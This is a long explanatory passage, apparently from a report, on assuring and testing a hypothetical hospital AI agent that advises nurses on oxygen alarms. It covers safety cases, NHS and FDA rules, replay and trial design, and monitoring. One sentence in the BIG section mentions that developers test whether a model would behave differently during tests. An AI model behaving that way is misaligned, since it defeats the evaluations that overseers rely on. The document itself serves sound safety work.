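Evidence supports a claim only if an argument connects the two. If the agent did well on 1,000 recorded alarms from intensive care, for instance, the hospital would still have to argue that alarms on Ward 5 are similar, and they may not be. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises an AI model's published safety case for putting evidence directly under a claim without a connecting argument.

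The safety case needs a separate argument for how far to trust the hazard analysis itself. The table covers only hazards that somebody thought of, so the hospital should also explain who looked for them and how. For example, engineers working without a ward nurse might never have thought of a badge on a jacket left over a chair.

Suppose the timed responses show that nurses reach the bed within a minute after 90% of alarms by day but only 60% at night. The oversight claim would then fail for night shifts. The hospital could limit the top claim to day shifts, add a nurse, or have the agent call the team automatically if nobody responds within a minute. With 112 alarms at night, the agent would make about 45 automatic calls, 26 of them needless if the mix of alarms stayed the same. The hospital would have to revisit the hazard analysis, because the needless calls could take the team away from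 other patients.

### AMLAS, SACE, PRAISE and BIG

Researchers at the University of York have developed methods for building safety arguments about AI. Three cover different parts of the system, and a fourth combines them.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers the machine-learning component. It has six stages:

1. Define the component's role and the hazards it could contribute to.
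2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model.
3. Justify the data used for training and testing.
4. Justify how the developers trained the model.
5. Verify that the model meets its requirements.
6. Check that it still meets them once it is part of the system.

Habli and colleagues illustrate AMLAS with software that learned from past records how to treat sepsis. One hazard was a sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, because this can disturb the heart rhythm. The software recommended a large change in 35% of 2,160 decisions, whereas clinicians had made large changes in 3% of them. The researchers added the relative change in dose to the data the model could use and penalised large jumps during training. The retrained model recommended large changes in 8% of decisions. This is a big improvement in one dangerous behaviour,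 but the rate was still nearly three times the clinicians', and the comparison doesn't show whether patients would do better.

The method also seems to suit medical products in general. Partners in a University of York project concluded that AMLAS fits closely with how manufacturers already work, and that healthcare needs extra guidance but not a separate method. A hospital that buys a ready-made language model will still have trouble with the third and fourth stages, because it usually can't inspect the training data or process.

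SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the wider system, including the staff and the setting. The developers argue that the system stays safe within the conditions it was designed for and outside them. On Ward 5, the designed conditions might include adult patients and a working network. The hospital would also have to show what happens if a 15-year-old arrives because the children's ward is full, or if the network fails. The argument also covers the hazardous situations in each setting and the requirements that control them. Most of the claims about oversight, safeguards and monitoring belong in the SACE argument.

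PRAISE, York's approach to principles-based ethics assurance, is a method for judging whether using the system is ethically acceptable. It takes four principles from medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. Transparency supports all four. Under the principle of justice, the hospital has to show that it shares benefits and risks fairly, and that no group bears only risk. Nurses would be such a group if they took the blame for the agent's errors and got no help from it. The ward could also meet its target for waiting times and still fail to satisfy this principle if the agent shortened the wait for help overall but lengthened it for patients with dark skin, whose oximeter readings tend to be too high.

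The BIG argument (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded) joins three levels of argument. The ethical argument is at the top, one or more system arguments support it, and arguments about the AI models support those. A hospital could trace one concern through all three. The ethical claim that patients with dark skin get help as quickly as others needs a system requirement, perhaps that an arterial blood sample is taken when the oximeter reading doesn't fit the patient's condition. That requirement needs a test of whether the model detects such mismatches.

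BIG treats general-purpose models, such as the one in the ward agent, separately. Their developers' safety arguments mostly concern dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help somebody build a weapon or would behave differently during tests. A hospital also needs to know whether the model can tell a slipped clip from a dying patient. Habli and colleagues propose that the hospital address this in the argument for the specific use, and link that argument to the developer's argument about the general model. They acknowledge that research on arguments for general-purpose models is at an early stage, and call for case studies of actual systems.

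### Two agents that talk to patients

The closest worked examples are in Aftab's (2025) doctoral thesis at York, *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, which takes two agents from hazard analysis to a safety case. Both agents interpret what the patient says with a trained classifier and choose their replies from prepared responses, so they are simpler than a language-model agent.

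The first was a prototype that calculates a daily insulin dose for women with diabetes in pregnancy. It multiplies the woman's weight in kilograms by 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the stage of pregnancy. Aftab went through the conversation message by message, asking what would happen if each one was missing, too large, too small or of the wrong kind. This exposed a deadly mix-up of units. A woman in late pregnancy who weighs 70 kilograms should get 63 units. If she gives her weight as 154 pounds and the agent reads this as kilograms, it will recommend 139 units.

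Aftab's requirements include asking for the weight in kilograms, confirming it before the calculation and training the classifier on both units. A range check might not catch a weight in pounds that is read as kilograms, because some people do weigh 154 kilograms. Confirmation could also fail if the agent repeats "154" without the unit and the woman recognises the number she gave. The finished safety case openly leaves unsupported the claim that the agent can handle its own uncertainty, because the prototype had no way to do this. This is a useful precedent for the ward agent, because a hospital can see from such a gap what work remains before use.

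The second agent, which Aftab gives the pseudonym "Hinata", telephones patients of several English hospital trusts after cataract surgery, asks about five warning symptoms and decides whether they should return to hospital. Aftab checked each flow of information for omissions, unintended messages, wrong timing and wrong values, categories close to the questions used in STPA. This analysis identified four hazards: failing to refer a patient who needs it, referring one who doesn't, referring too late, and mistaking one patient for another. Aftab traced these hazards to failures such as misunderstood answers, then derived requirements for the agent, its classifier and the training data.

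The classifier must recognise at least 90% of statements about critical symptoms. At exactly 90%, it would miss one in ten, so the safety argument depends heavily on later checks. The agent reads a summary back to the patient, and two reviewers can compare the transcript with the agent's conclusions, but only when the agent is uncertain or the case is selected for routine sampling. The reviewers may therefore never see a mistake if the agent was confident and the patient didn't correct it. In workshops, developers and clinicians rated the likelihood of a missed referral as "low", which is weaker evidence than a count of missed referrals.

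A reader of the safety case would also need to check the risk scores. Aftab multiplies likelihood by severity to get 8 for a missed referral and 4 for a needless one. The NHS risk matrix printed in the thesis gives 3 and 1 for the same ratings. On that matrix's scale, a 4 means the hospital must eliminate or control the risk. The mistake does not change the conclusion, since both methods class the missed referral as undesirable and the needless one as acceptable.

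Aftab then interviewed one technical and two clinical people who knew the system. They found the hazards realistic, and a medical director valued the safety case as "a governance wrapper". This is encouraging, but interviews with three people close to the project can't show that the safety case would convince an outsider or that it made patients safer.

### The infusion-pump project

A hazard analysis can also start from the work that staff already do. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* describes a project on pumps that would control drugs given through a drip in intensive care. The researchers studied the whole clinical system, using three methods of analysis and four scenarios with different levels of automation.

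One hazard analysis method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), maps how work varies from day to day. In one example, written procedure suggested that nurses should always have a prescription before giving a drug, but in emergencies doctors sometimes told them to go ahead and wrote the prescription later. A pump that required an electronic prescription would follow the procedure but could delay urgent treatment.

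The ward agent could have a similar problem. A nurse who finds a patient with blue lips may shout for help and never touch the phone. If the agent counts only button presses as a response, it will treat the alarm as unanswered and may start alerting other staff. The analysts are more likely to discover this by watching nurses respond to alarms than by reading the emergency procedure.

SAM produced six recommendations and a series of papers, but no safety case for a particular pump. It advised hospitals to train clinicians so that they keep their core skills and understand the limits of AI, and to consider new specialist roles. It advised developers to plan for handovers between the machine and staff, and for variation in how people work. The most useful recommendation for the ward agent is to analyse hazards across the whole clinical pathway, because a call to the emergency team can harm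 a patient on another ward.

### The maker's case and the hospital's

England has separate clinical-safety standards for organisations that make health software and those that use it. Both date from 2009, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. DCB0129 requires the maker to manage clinical risks throughout development, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 applies to hospitals and other care organisations that deploy the software.

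The hospital uses the maker's safety case as one input to its own. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires the maker to submit a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log that are good enough for the hospital to make its own informed assessment. According to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, the hospital must then confirm that the maker meets DCB0129, consider how its staff will use the software and assess the clinical risks itself.

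The hospital needs its own assessment because much of the risk depends on facts the maker doesn't have. The maker of the ward agent can test whether a message leaves the software within 20 seconds, but it can't know whether Ward 5's phones lose signal near the lifts, how many nurses work there at night, or whether the emergency team also covers another building. In the first section's example, the risk of death rose from 1 to 3 in 1,000 alarms with the same software because a short-staffed ward caught fewer errors. A maker that tested only on the better-staffed ward could honestly report the lower figure.

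The hospital also depends on the maker to tell it about changes it can't discover by itself, such as the latest version of the language model handling missing blood tests differently. The hospital should tell the maker when the agent gives dangerous advice, since other hospitals may be using the same version.

The current versions of the two standards date from 2018, before hospitals had language-model agents. Between January and July 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with makers, care providers and safety officers. All of them wanted to keep mandatory standards and identified gaps, including the governance of AI. Participants also called for better monitoring after installation and clearer consequences for organisations that don't comply. They concluded that no existing standard could replace the current two, although the trade publication HTN reports that the later consultation still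 asked about alternatives.

That consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England plans to publish a summary of the responses and its proposed approach to the revision. Some new guidance and templates may come quickly, while other changes will take longer.

The revised standards may also have more legal force. NHS England's guidance for developers describes the current standards as legally required, but according to the review, care bodies need only "have regard to" them. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to be mandatory and to apply to IT suppliers as well.

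### No complete specification

Engineers can test an ordinary infusion pump against a list of every dose it should deliver, but they can't list every correct answer for a language model that accepts any text. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) describes this as a basic difficulty with autonomous systems, whose goals people can define only in part. A person asked to drive from York to London works out the missing details along the way, while the developer of a self-driving car leaves those decisions to a machine. The instruction "Advise the nurse about low oxygen" leaves just as many details open.

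Fixed rules work well for ruling out known dangers in the agent's advice, even without a complete specification. They can check that each message contains one of the four permitted kinds of advice, and that none recommends waiting before somebody has seen the patient. They work less well for checking the inference behind the advice, because no rule can define the correct interpretation of every patient's record. The hospital has to rely on tests to check that inference, and it can test only a small share of the situations the agent will encounter.

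Some risk will therefore remain. Feakins and colleagues describe the British principle that an organisation should reduce risk until further reduction would take effort grossly out of proportion to the benefit. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or pay for more protection. For the ward agent, the medical director might decide, for example, whether a second oximeter at every bed is worth the cost.

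### Searching for supporting evidence

The people who write a safety case usually want to use the system, so they may look for evidence in its favour and stop when they have enough. In 2006, for example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a safety case. The official review found that those who prepared the safety case had treated it as paperwork and had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years.

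Critics of safety cases for advanced AI models make a similar argument. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that developers need only produce one convincing case, after which "testing can stop".

Feakins and colleagues reply that these critics describe safety cases done badly. In their view, a proper case grows out of risk management that begins before development and continues until the system is retired. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not just because test flights didn't crash. They find that much of the work on advanced AI models concentrates on tests shortly before release. Their paper is about catastrophes those models might cause, but the same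 distinction applies to hospitals. Aftab analysed Hinata when it was already telephoning patients, so the analysis could improve the agent but could not inform the decision to start using it.

The reply describes a good safety case, but it doesn't remove the temptation to write a bad one. A hospital that has paid for an agent and announced it in the local news will find it hard to conclude that the agent is unsafe. There is also little proof that safety cases work. Habli and colleagues, who support them, acknowledge that industries adopted them because they seemed sensible, without conclusive evidence that they help.

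A hospital can at least make it harder to look only for favourable evidence. It can fill in the last column of the safety-case table before any results arrive, and assign the search for the findings listed there to someone who had no part in buying the agent. Some researchers on advanced AI go further and propose a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, for reviewers to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence has reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. This is a weak objection to using both, because a doctor who spent a day arguing that the ward agent would kill somebody might well find a hazard that its supporters had missed.

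### When the ward changes

A safety case describes a system at a single point in time, and both the agent and the ward will change. The maker may update the language model, or the hospital may start admitting surgical patients to Ward 5. Habli and colleagues therefore want safety cases to change along with the system and the evidence about it.

A safety case is easier to update if the hospital records which facts each claim depends on. If the hospital changed the language model, it would have to review its claims about inference and advice, but it could keep its evidence about badges and network failures. If it cut night staff, it would have to review the claim about oversight even if the software had not changed. The top claim would not cover surgical patients, so the agent should not advise on them until the hospital has extended the case.

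Keeping a safety case current can be expensive. Hinata's requirements call for retraining at least every three months, and sooner if accuracy falls by more than 3%. Each retraining produces a new model, so the developers would have to repeat the earlier tests at least four times a year. If a hospital can't afford to do this for the ward agent, it could keep using a version it has tested and delay the update, unless the update fixes a dangerous fault.

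Gradual changes are harder to catch because nobody announces them. After six months of good advice, nurses on Ward 5 might begin to trust the message "probable probe fault" and stop going to the bed. The software, staffing levels and written procedure would be the same, but the claim about oversight would no longer be true. The hospital would notice only if it kept measuring how often nurses went to check.

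## Testing before use and monitoring afterwards

A hospital should have evidence that an agent is safe before installing it, but it can't see how the agent performs on its wards until it is installed. Developers and hospitals therefore test in stages. They start with past records, where bad advice can't hurt anyone, and move closer to patient care only if the results are good.

### Replay of past cases

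In a replay, researchers feed the agent the recorded data from an old alarm, minute by minute, and compare its advice with what staff found at the bedside. They can run the same 1,000 alarms on every new version of the agent with little effort.

When researchers test the agent by replaying past cases, they must give it each value only once it had appeared in the record. If a nurse charted a blood pressure late, a replay that supplies it at the time of measurement gives the agent information it would not have had on the ward. Researchers also have to hide notes that staff corrected or completed later.

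Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* describes a test of an agent called MIRA. The agent worked on hundreds of real emergency department cases inside a simulated record system, where it interviewed patients, ordered tests and proposed treatments. It matched or exceeded doctors on many of the conditions, but not all.

Researchers can't learn from a replay what would have happened if staff had followed the agent's advice. Suppose a nurse called the emergency team within three minutes and the patient, who had an embolism, recovered. If the agent advises "recheck in 30 minutes" in the replay, the advice was clearly wrong, but nobody can say whether the patient would have died. The agent may also request an action that staff didn't take. If it asks for the probe to be reseated and nobody reseated it that night, the record has no subsequent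 reading to give the agent. A simulator can generate one, but the rest of the test then depends on the simulator. Replay is therefore most reliable for the agent's first message and less reliable with each later one.

### Removing and corrupting the data

Old records rarely contain every fault that a hospital worries about. Testers can create missing faults by taking the data from an alarm whose cause they know and damaging it on purpose.

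| Change to the recorded alarm | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Delete the day's blood tests | State that they are missing, and not treat the gap as reassuring |
| Make the last blood pressure four hours old | Stop relying on it and ask for a new one |
| Raise every oxygen reading by three points | Still advise a check if the patient's breathing doesn't fit the reading |
| Insert the next patient's readings | Ask the nurse to confirm who is in the bed |
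| Place a nurse's badge beside an unattended bed | Alert somebody else if nobody replies |

Testers should run the original and damaged versions of the record several times each, because the advice can vary between runs even when the data are the same. Six faults, each present or absent, make 64 combinations, so running each one five times takes 320 runs per alarm. Testing only the undamaged record, each fault alone and each pair reduces this to 22 combinations and 110 runs. But this could miss a failure that occurs only with three or more faults at once, and the ward case has four: a poor waveform, an old blood pressure reading, no blood tests and a vague location for the nurse.

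Hospitals can also run the damaged cases with nurses in a mock ward. This would add the human check that was missing from the Wharton simulation. It would also test the staff who usually get the agent's advice first, which the trauma display study did not do. Even a realistic mock ward can't show how often each fault happens in real use. If the agent fails 20 of 100 tests in which it receives another patient's readings, the hospital still has to find out how often its monitors mix up patients.

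### MATRIX

Testers who make up their own cases may overlook whole kinds of danger. Lim, He and colleagues (2025), in *MATRIX*, derive the tests from a hazard analysis instead. Their method is for agents that question patients about their symptoms, and it has five steps:

1. List the kinds of things a patient may say. The team found 17, including small talk and an emergency outside the agent's remit.
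2. Define how the agent should respond to each. This produced 28 expected behaviours.
3. Ask how each behaviour could go wrong, using a set of keywords. This produced 40 hazardous scenarios.
4. Have a language model play a patient in each scenario chosen for testing.
5. Have another model, the judge, read the conversation and mark it as a pass or a fail, with reasons.

The team used this method to test five models in 2,100 conversations, covering 14 of the hazards in ten clinical areas. A hospital could adapt it for the ward agent by requiring at least one test for every entry in its hazard log, which would make gaps in the testing easy to see.

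The results depend on the judge, so Lim and colleagues tested judges on 240 written conversations. Another model had added hazardous behaviour to 160 of these. Ten clinicians labelled 24 conversations each. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified 99.9% of the hazardous conversations, and the clinicians identified 95%. Both correctly identified 84% of the safe conversations as safe.

Two-thirds of these conversations were hazardous, far more than would be tolerable in a real hospital. If only 10 of 1,000 conversations were hazardous, the judge would probably catch all 10, but it would also flag about 158 of the 990 safe ones, so only 6% of its flags would be correct. This is acceptable if someone has time to read all 168 flagged conversations. The planted hazards may also have been more obvious than those an agent produces by accident, and the clinical areas were mostly planned care, such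 as cataracts and hernias, rather than emergencies.

### Models as judges

Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, ask what evidence a judging model can supply for a safety argument. Although two of them also worked on MATRIX, they say the judge in such a system needs rigorous evaluation before a safety case can rely on the system.

Clegg and colleagues are mainly concerned about omissions. They say the only way to check for these so far is to compare the output with the source material by hand. Common scores for machine-written text do not detect missing information, because they measure how closely the text resembles a reference. AI judges have performed best at sorting text into categories, such as MATRIX's pass and fail, where they do not have to write a long answer that could itself leave something out.

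Whether an omission matters depends on the patient. Clegg and colleagues give the example of bleomycin, a cancer drug that can leave the lungs permanently sensitive to high levels of oxygen. Patients routinely receive such levels under anaesthetic, which can cause fatal lung scarring in someone who had bleomycin years ago. Leaving an old prescription out of a summary may be harmless for most drugs but deadly for this one. Hospitals used to put a warning sticker on the front of these patients' paper notes.

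Clegg and colleagues propose combining several weighted measures and sending a case to a person when the evaluators disagree. If omissions could occur often, the developer would also have to show that they can't contribute to a known hazard, which requires a reliable way to detect omissions.

Having people review cases where the judges disagree would catch some errors, but not those where every judge overlooks the same fact. Suppose the ward agent's message doesn't mention that the patient has been immobile for four days. A judge that sees only the message can't detect the omission. A judge that also sees the record must still infer that four days in bed matters, which the agent failed to do. Testers can partly avoid this problem by planting one vital fact in each test record and checking whether the advice takes it into account. The check is then a yes-or-no question, but it covers only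 facts that the testers thought of.

### Silent running

In silent running, the agent works on live data but staff don't see its advice. The hospital learns how often readings arrive late, how many messages nurses would receive each night, and whether the agent can keep up when ten alarms sound at once. It can also compare the agent's estimates with what nurses find at the bedside, if they record it.

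Researchers at seven Mount Sinai hospitals in New York compared a model's predictions with nurses' predictions of whether patients would be admitted, in nearly 50,000 emergency visits (Becker's Hospital Review, *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*). According to epocrates, the model was right 85.4% of the time and the nurses 81.6%. The nurses' published error rates imply that about 20% of patients were admitted, so predicting "not admitted" for everybody would have been right about 80% of the time. The share of admissions identified is more informative, and it was 70.8% for the model and 64.8% for the nurses. Admission is also much easier to count than an emergency, because every hospital records it.

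The care that patients receive can make a correct warning look false. Suppose the silent agent estimates a 90% chance that a patient is really short of oxygen, and a nurse who has noticed the patient's blue lips gives oxygen at once. An hour later the patient is well, so a researcher who looks only at the outcome would count the warning as a false alarm. It is better to check the warning against what the nurse saw at the bedside.

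A hospital that tests an agent silently, with its advice hidden from staff, needs a rule for what happens if the advice indicates that a patient may be dying. A doctor could watch the messages and step in, but the test would no longer be fully silent. Without such a doctor, a correct warning might go unread. Either way, the test provides no evidence about how nurses respond to the advice.

### Supervised use and the AMIE study

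In supervised use, staff or patients receive the agent's advice while somebody watches and can intervene. Google's AMIE, a system that questions patients and suggests diagnoses, has been through this stage at a primary care clinic in Boston. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes how patients typed their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment, while a doctor watched on a shared screen. The doctor had to stop the chat if there was a risk of harm, or if the patient became very distressed or asked to stop.

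The results appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that none of the 98 conversations analysed needed a safety stop. The researchers flagged one hallucination and made clinical clarifications in five cases. The March preprint counts only three remarks by supervisors, one of which corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The two versions evidently counted different things, and the number of safety stops reflects none of these problems. Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026) adds that one clinician rated a conversation somewhat harmful because the mention of lymphoma, a blood cancer, may have made the patient anxious.

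The AMIE study did not test emergency care. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed it, and the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. AMIE also had no live readings to interpret, and nobody had to act on its output within minutes.

Zero events in 98 conversations doesn't mean that the rate is zero. Let *p* be the true chance of a safety stop in each conversation. If the conversations are independent, the chance of no stops in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a run with no stops would have only a 5% chance of happening:

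(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

If a study of n cases records no events, the 95% upper confidence bound on the event rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. AMIE had no safety stops in 98 conversations, so the bound is 3.1%, and the result is compatible with a safety stop in one of every 33 conversations. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a study needs about 3,000 cases with no events, or about 4,700 if one event occurs.

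The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. After 50 conversations, the AMIE team switched to a smaller language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, because responses were slow. The team expected little loss of quality, but each model was used in only about 50 conversations, so the bound for either one alone is about 6%. Another five patients dropped out because the system failed. Excluding them is reasonable when measuring the safety of completed conversations, but on a ward a failed session would be a hazard.

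For the ward agent, only patients who are truly short of oxygen count towards the rate of missed shortages. To show that fewer than 1 in 100 such patients wait over five minutes for help, the hospital needs 300 real shortages with no late response. In the earlier invented figures, 48 of 112 alarms were real, so this would take 700 alarms, or nearly a year at 60 a month. If 30 of the 300 patients had dark skin, the hospital could show only that fewer than 1 in 10 patients in that group wait that long.

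### Controlled trials

To find out whether the agent helps patients, a hospital has to compare patients treated with and without it. The easiest way to do this is to compare results before and after installation. Taylor and colleagues evaluated an AI tool for emergency triage in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*. According to the software vendor iatroX, the study covered 174,648 visits at three sites. The share of critical-care patients whom nurses identified rose from 78.8% to 83.1%, and the median time from arrival to the first care area fell from 12 minutes to 8.

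If these figures are right, nurses overlooked about 169 of every 1,000 critical-care patients with the tool, compared with 212 without it, a useful fall of a fifth. However, other changes at the three sites, such as extra staff, could explain part of this before-and-after difference. Commercial interests are another reason to want an independent repeat. Taylor's co-authors on *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated the economics of such tools, include employees of the diagnostics company Danaher.

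The tool is also much narrower than an agent. JikGuard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* explains that the tool is not a large language model and that it shows its recommendation on the triage nurse's screen. The nurse is already with the patient, and the recommendation covers one decision at a fixed point in the visit. The ward agent, by contrast, has to decide when to speak, what to look up and what to advise, often when nobody is at the bedside.

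Randomly allocating patients removes most of the doubt about whether other changes caused a result. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a study that randomised 18,000 adults equally to AI-supported triage or one of two traditional systems. Complications occurred in 4.42% of patients with the AI and 10.25% with the Manchester Triage System, and the odds of dying in the department were 61% lower. These effects are surprisingly large for a tool that mainly changes who is seen first. The paper has a single author, and other hospitals should repeat the study before anybody relies on it.

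Rare outcomes need very large trials. For two groups with event rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual formula for the number of patients in each is

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The factor 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false positive. The ward trial would need about 430 patients with a real shortage in each group to detect a fall in late responses from 10% to 5%, and almost 4,700 in each group to detect a fall in deaths from 1% to 0.5%.

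The hospital would also have to randomise whole wards, since a nurse who has used the agent for one patient may treat the next one differently. Patients on the same ward tend to have similar results, so each patient adds less information, as with the correlated judges described earlier. By the same formula, with 50 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.02, the trial needs about twice as many patients (1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98) as one that randomises individual patients. By the time the trial ends, the developer may well have replaced the language model.

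### What to monitor

Even a good trial covers only the wards, staff and software included in it, so the hospital has to keep measuring the agent's performance once it is in routine use.

| What to watch | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | Review the day before every cardiac arrest, unexpected death and transfer to intensive care, including those with no message from the agent | Patients whom nurses rescued despite the agent don't appear |
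| Time to action | Count the minutes from the alarm until somebody reaches the bed, separately for day and night | A good average can hide a few very long waits |
| Refusals by staff | Record each refusal and what the nurse found | Refusals may fall because the advice improved or because nurses stopped checking |
| Results by patient group | Compare misses and delays by skin tone, age and language | An oximeter that reads too high also hides the misses |
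| Sensor changes | Log every new type of probe, monitor or setting | The new readings may look normal but run slightly higher |
| Model updates | Store the version number with each message | The supplier may change the model without notice |

Missed emergencies matter most, but they are too rare to show quickly that the agent has become worse. Suppose the agent misses 1% of real shortages and an update raises this to 3%. With 60 alarms a month, about 26 of them real, there is a 45% chance of no misses in the first month and a 9% chance of none in the first three months.

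The nurses' behaviour would reveal a problem sooner. If they usually go to the bed after 90% of alarms, 60 alarms should lead to about 54 visits, and chance alone would rarely push the number below 49. So a month with 45 visits would be a clear sign that something had changed, probably before any patient came to harm.

### When an update requires retesting

There is little research on how long test results stay valid. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) classified 262 papers on testing agents and similar systems, and counted 105 mainly about behaviour and only 14 mainly about validity over time. They also argue that testing only the part that changed is not enough, because agents often fail through how the model, memory, tools and people work together. In the ward agent, for example, a new database tool might return a blank where the old one returned "not measured".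 Both tools would work correctly, but the language model might handle the blank badly.

The amount of retesting should depend on what the update could affect:

- If the developer changes the language model, its instructions or a tool, or the hospital changes a sensor, testers should repeat the replays and the tests with damaged data. The new version should then run silently beside the old one.
- If the developer changes only the wording or layout of messages, the hospital should test them with nurses, because a reassuring phrase can keep a nurse from going to the bed.
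- If the hospital wants the agent to cover new patients, new users or a new kind of advice, it should go through all the stages again, including supervised use.
- If an update fixes a dangerous fault, the hospital can install it after a quick replay and supervise it closely, or switch the agent off until the tests are done.

A change that can't affect the data, advice, display or timing, such as a new invoice format, needs no clinical retest.

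Clinicians should read every case in which the old and new versions of the agent consistently disagree, because comparing error totals can miss new errors. Suppose each version gives wrong advice on 40 of 1,000 recorded alarms. The new version may have corrected 25 of the old errors and made 25 new ones, some of them worse.

### Reporting incidents

One hospital may see a particular failure only once, so hospitals need to pool their experience. In August 2026, the American patient-safety nonprofit ECRI (2026) extended its Problem Reporting Network to errors, malfunctions and near misses that involve AI. The network has collected reports about medical devices since 1972. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a danger, they warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

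ECRI says that no central healthcare system tracks how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often these reach patients. Of the 124 people it surveyed, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. A survey this small can't establish national rates, but it is worrying, given their roles, that a third of respondents didn't know whether they had seen an error.

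Many incidents will never reach the network. TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026) cites data from a US government watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, showing that about half of patient safety events go unreported. ECRI attributes this partly to complicated reporting systems. Its *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* (2026) also points to a culture of blame that discourages staff from coming forward. A nurse who followed the agent's bad advice may fear punishment. Staff are even less likely to report a warning the agent failed to give, because they may not know it was missing.

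The number of reports is a poor measure of safety because hospitals report different shares of their errors. Suppose staff at one hospital report half of the agent's errors and send in 20 reports, while staff at another report one in 20 and send in five. The second hospital looks safer, but it had 100 errors and the first had 40. Even these totals would be hard to compare without data on how often each hospital used the agent. Reports are more useful for discovering new kinds of failure, because one clear report of a monitor that mixed up two patients can lead every other hospital to check its own monitors.

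ECRI may eventually have better data on rates. In December 2026, it announced a contract with the FDA to analyse 12 months of performance data on AI devices in American hospitals and publish the results in an online tool. It was still recruiting hospitals, so the results will take time. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, has urged hospitals that buy AI devices to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). On Ward 5, somebody on duty at night, such as the nurse in charge, should be able to take a device offline without waiting for a committee if it gives dangerous advice.

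## Regulation and responsibility

A hospital can decide who may switch an agent off at night. Regulators decide whether a company may sell the agent, and courts decide who pays if its advice harms a patient. The regulators' and courts' decisions depend partly on how much of the agent's advice a nurse can check in an emergency.

### The four American criteria

Under American law, software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is normally a medical device, which the FDA regulates. In December 2016, Congress exempted software that supports clinicians' decisions, but only if it meets all four criteria set out in the law. The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026.

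| Criterion | The ward agent |
|---|---|
| 1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from sensors | Fails, because it analyses continuous oximeter and heart-rate readings |
| 2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Fails, because the FDA does not count a stream of sensor readings as medical information |
| 3. It gives a clinician recommendations, not a specific directive | Probably fails with "call the emergency team", but might pass with a list of options |
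| 4. It lets the clinician review the basis for the advice independently, and so not rely mainly on the software | Fails, because the decision is urgent |

The FDA uses "pattern" for repeated measurements, such as a series of oximeter readings, and treats a single blood pressure reading as ordinary medical information. The ward agent uses both. Limiting the agent to values already saved in the patient's record would not avoid the problem, because one of the FDA's examples of a device is software that analyses hourly oxygen saturation and heart rate, taken for instance from the record, to spot deterioration and alert a clinician. Removing the repeated readings would not be enough either, because the FDA also counts software as a device if it analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and raises an alarm.

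Software is more likely to meet the criterion on recommendations if it offers a choice of actions. The agent could list "reseat the probe, call the ward doctor or call the emergency team" instead of naming one action, but a nurse would take longer to read the list, and the agent would still fail the other criteria.

The FDA recommends that software show what is unknown about the patient, including missing or corrupted data, so that clinicians can review the basis for its advice. The display of gaps proposed earlier would do this, but it would not make the agent exempt, because the FDA holds that a clinician making a critical, time-sensitive decision is "unlikely to have sufficient time" to review that basis, however well the software presents it.

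The ward agent is therefore a medical device in the FDA's view. Before selling it, the company must meet the requirements for devices, which can include FDA clearance or approval. Other functions of the same product can be exempt. For example, if the agent also helped staff assemble discharge papers, the device rules might not cover that function, but they would still cover the emergency advice.

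### What changed in January 2026

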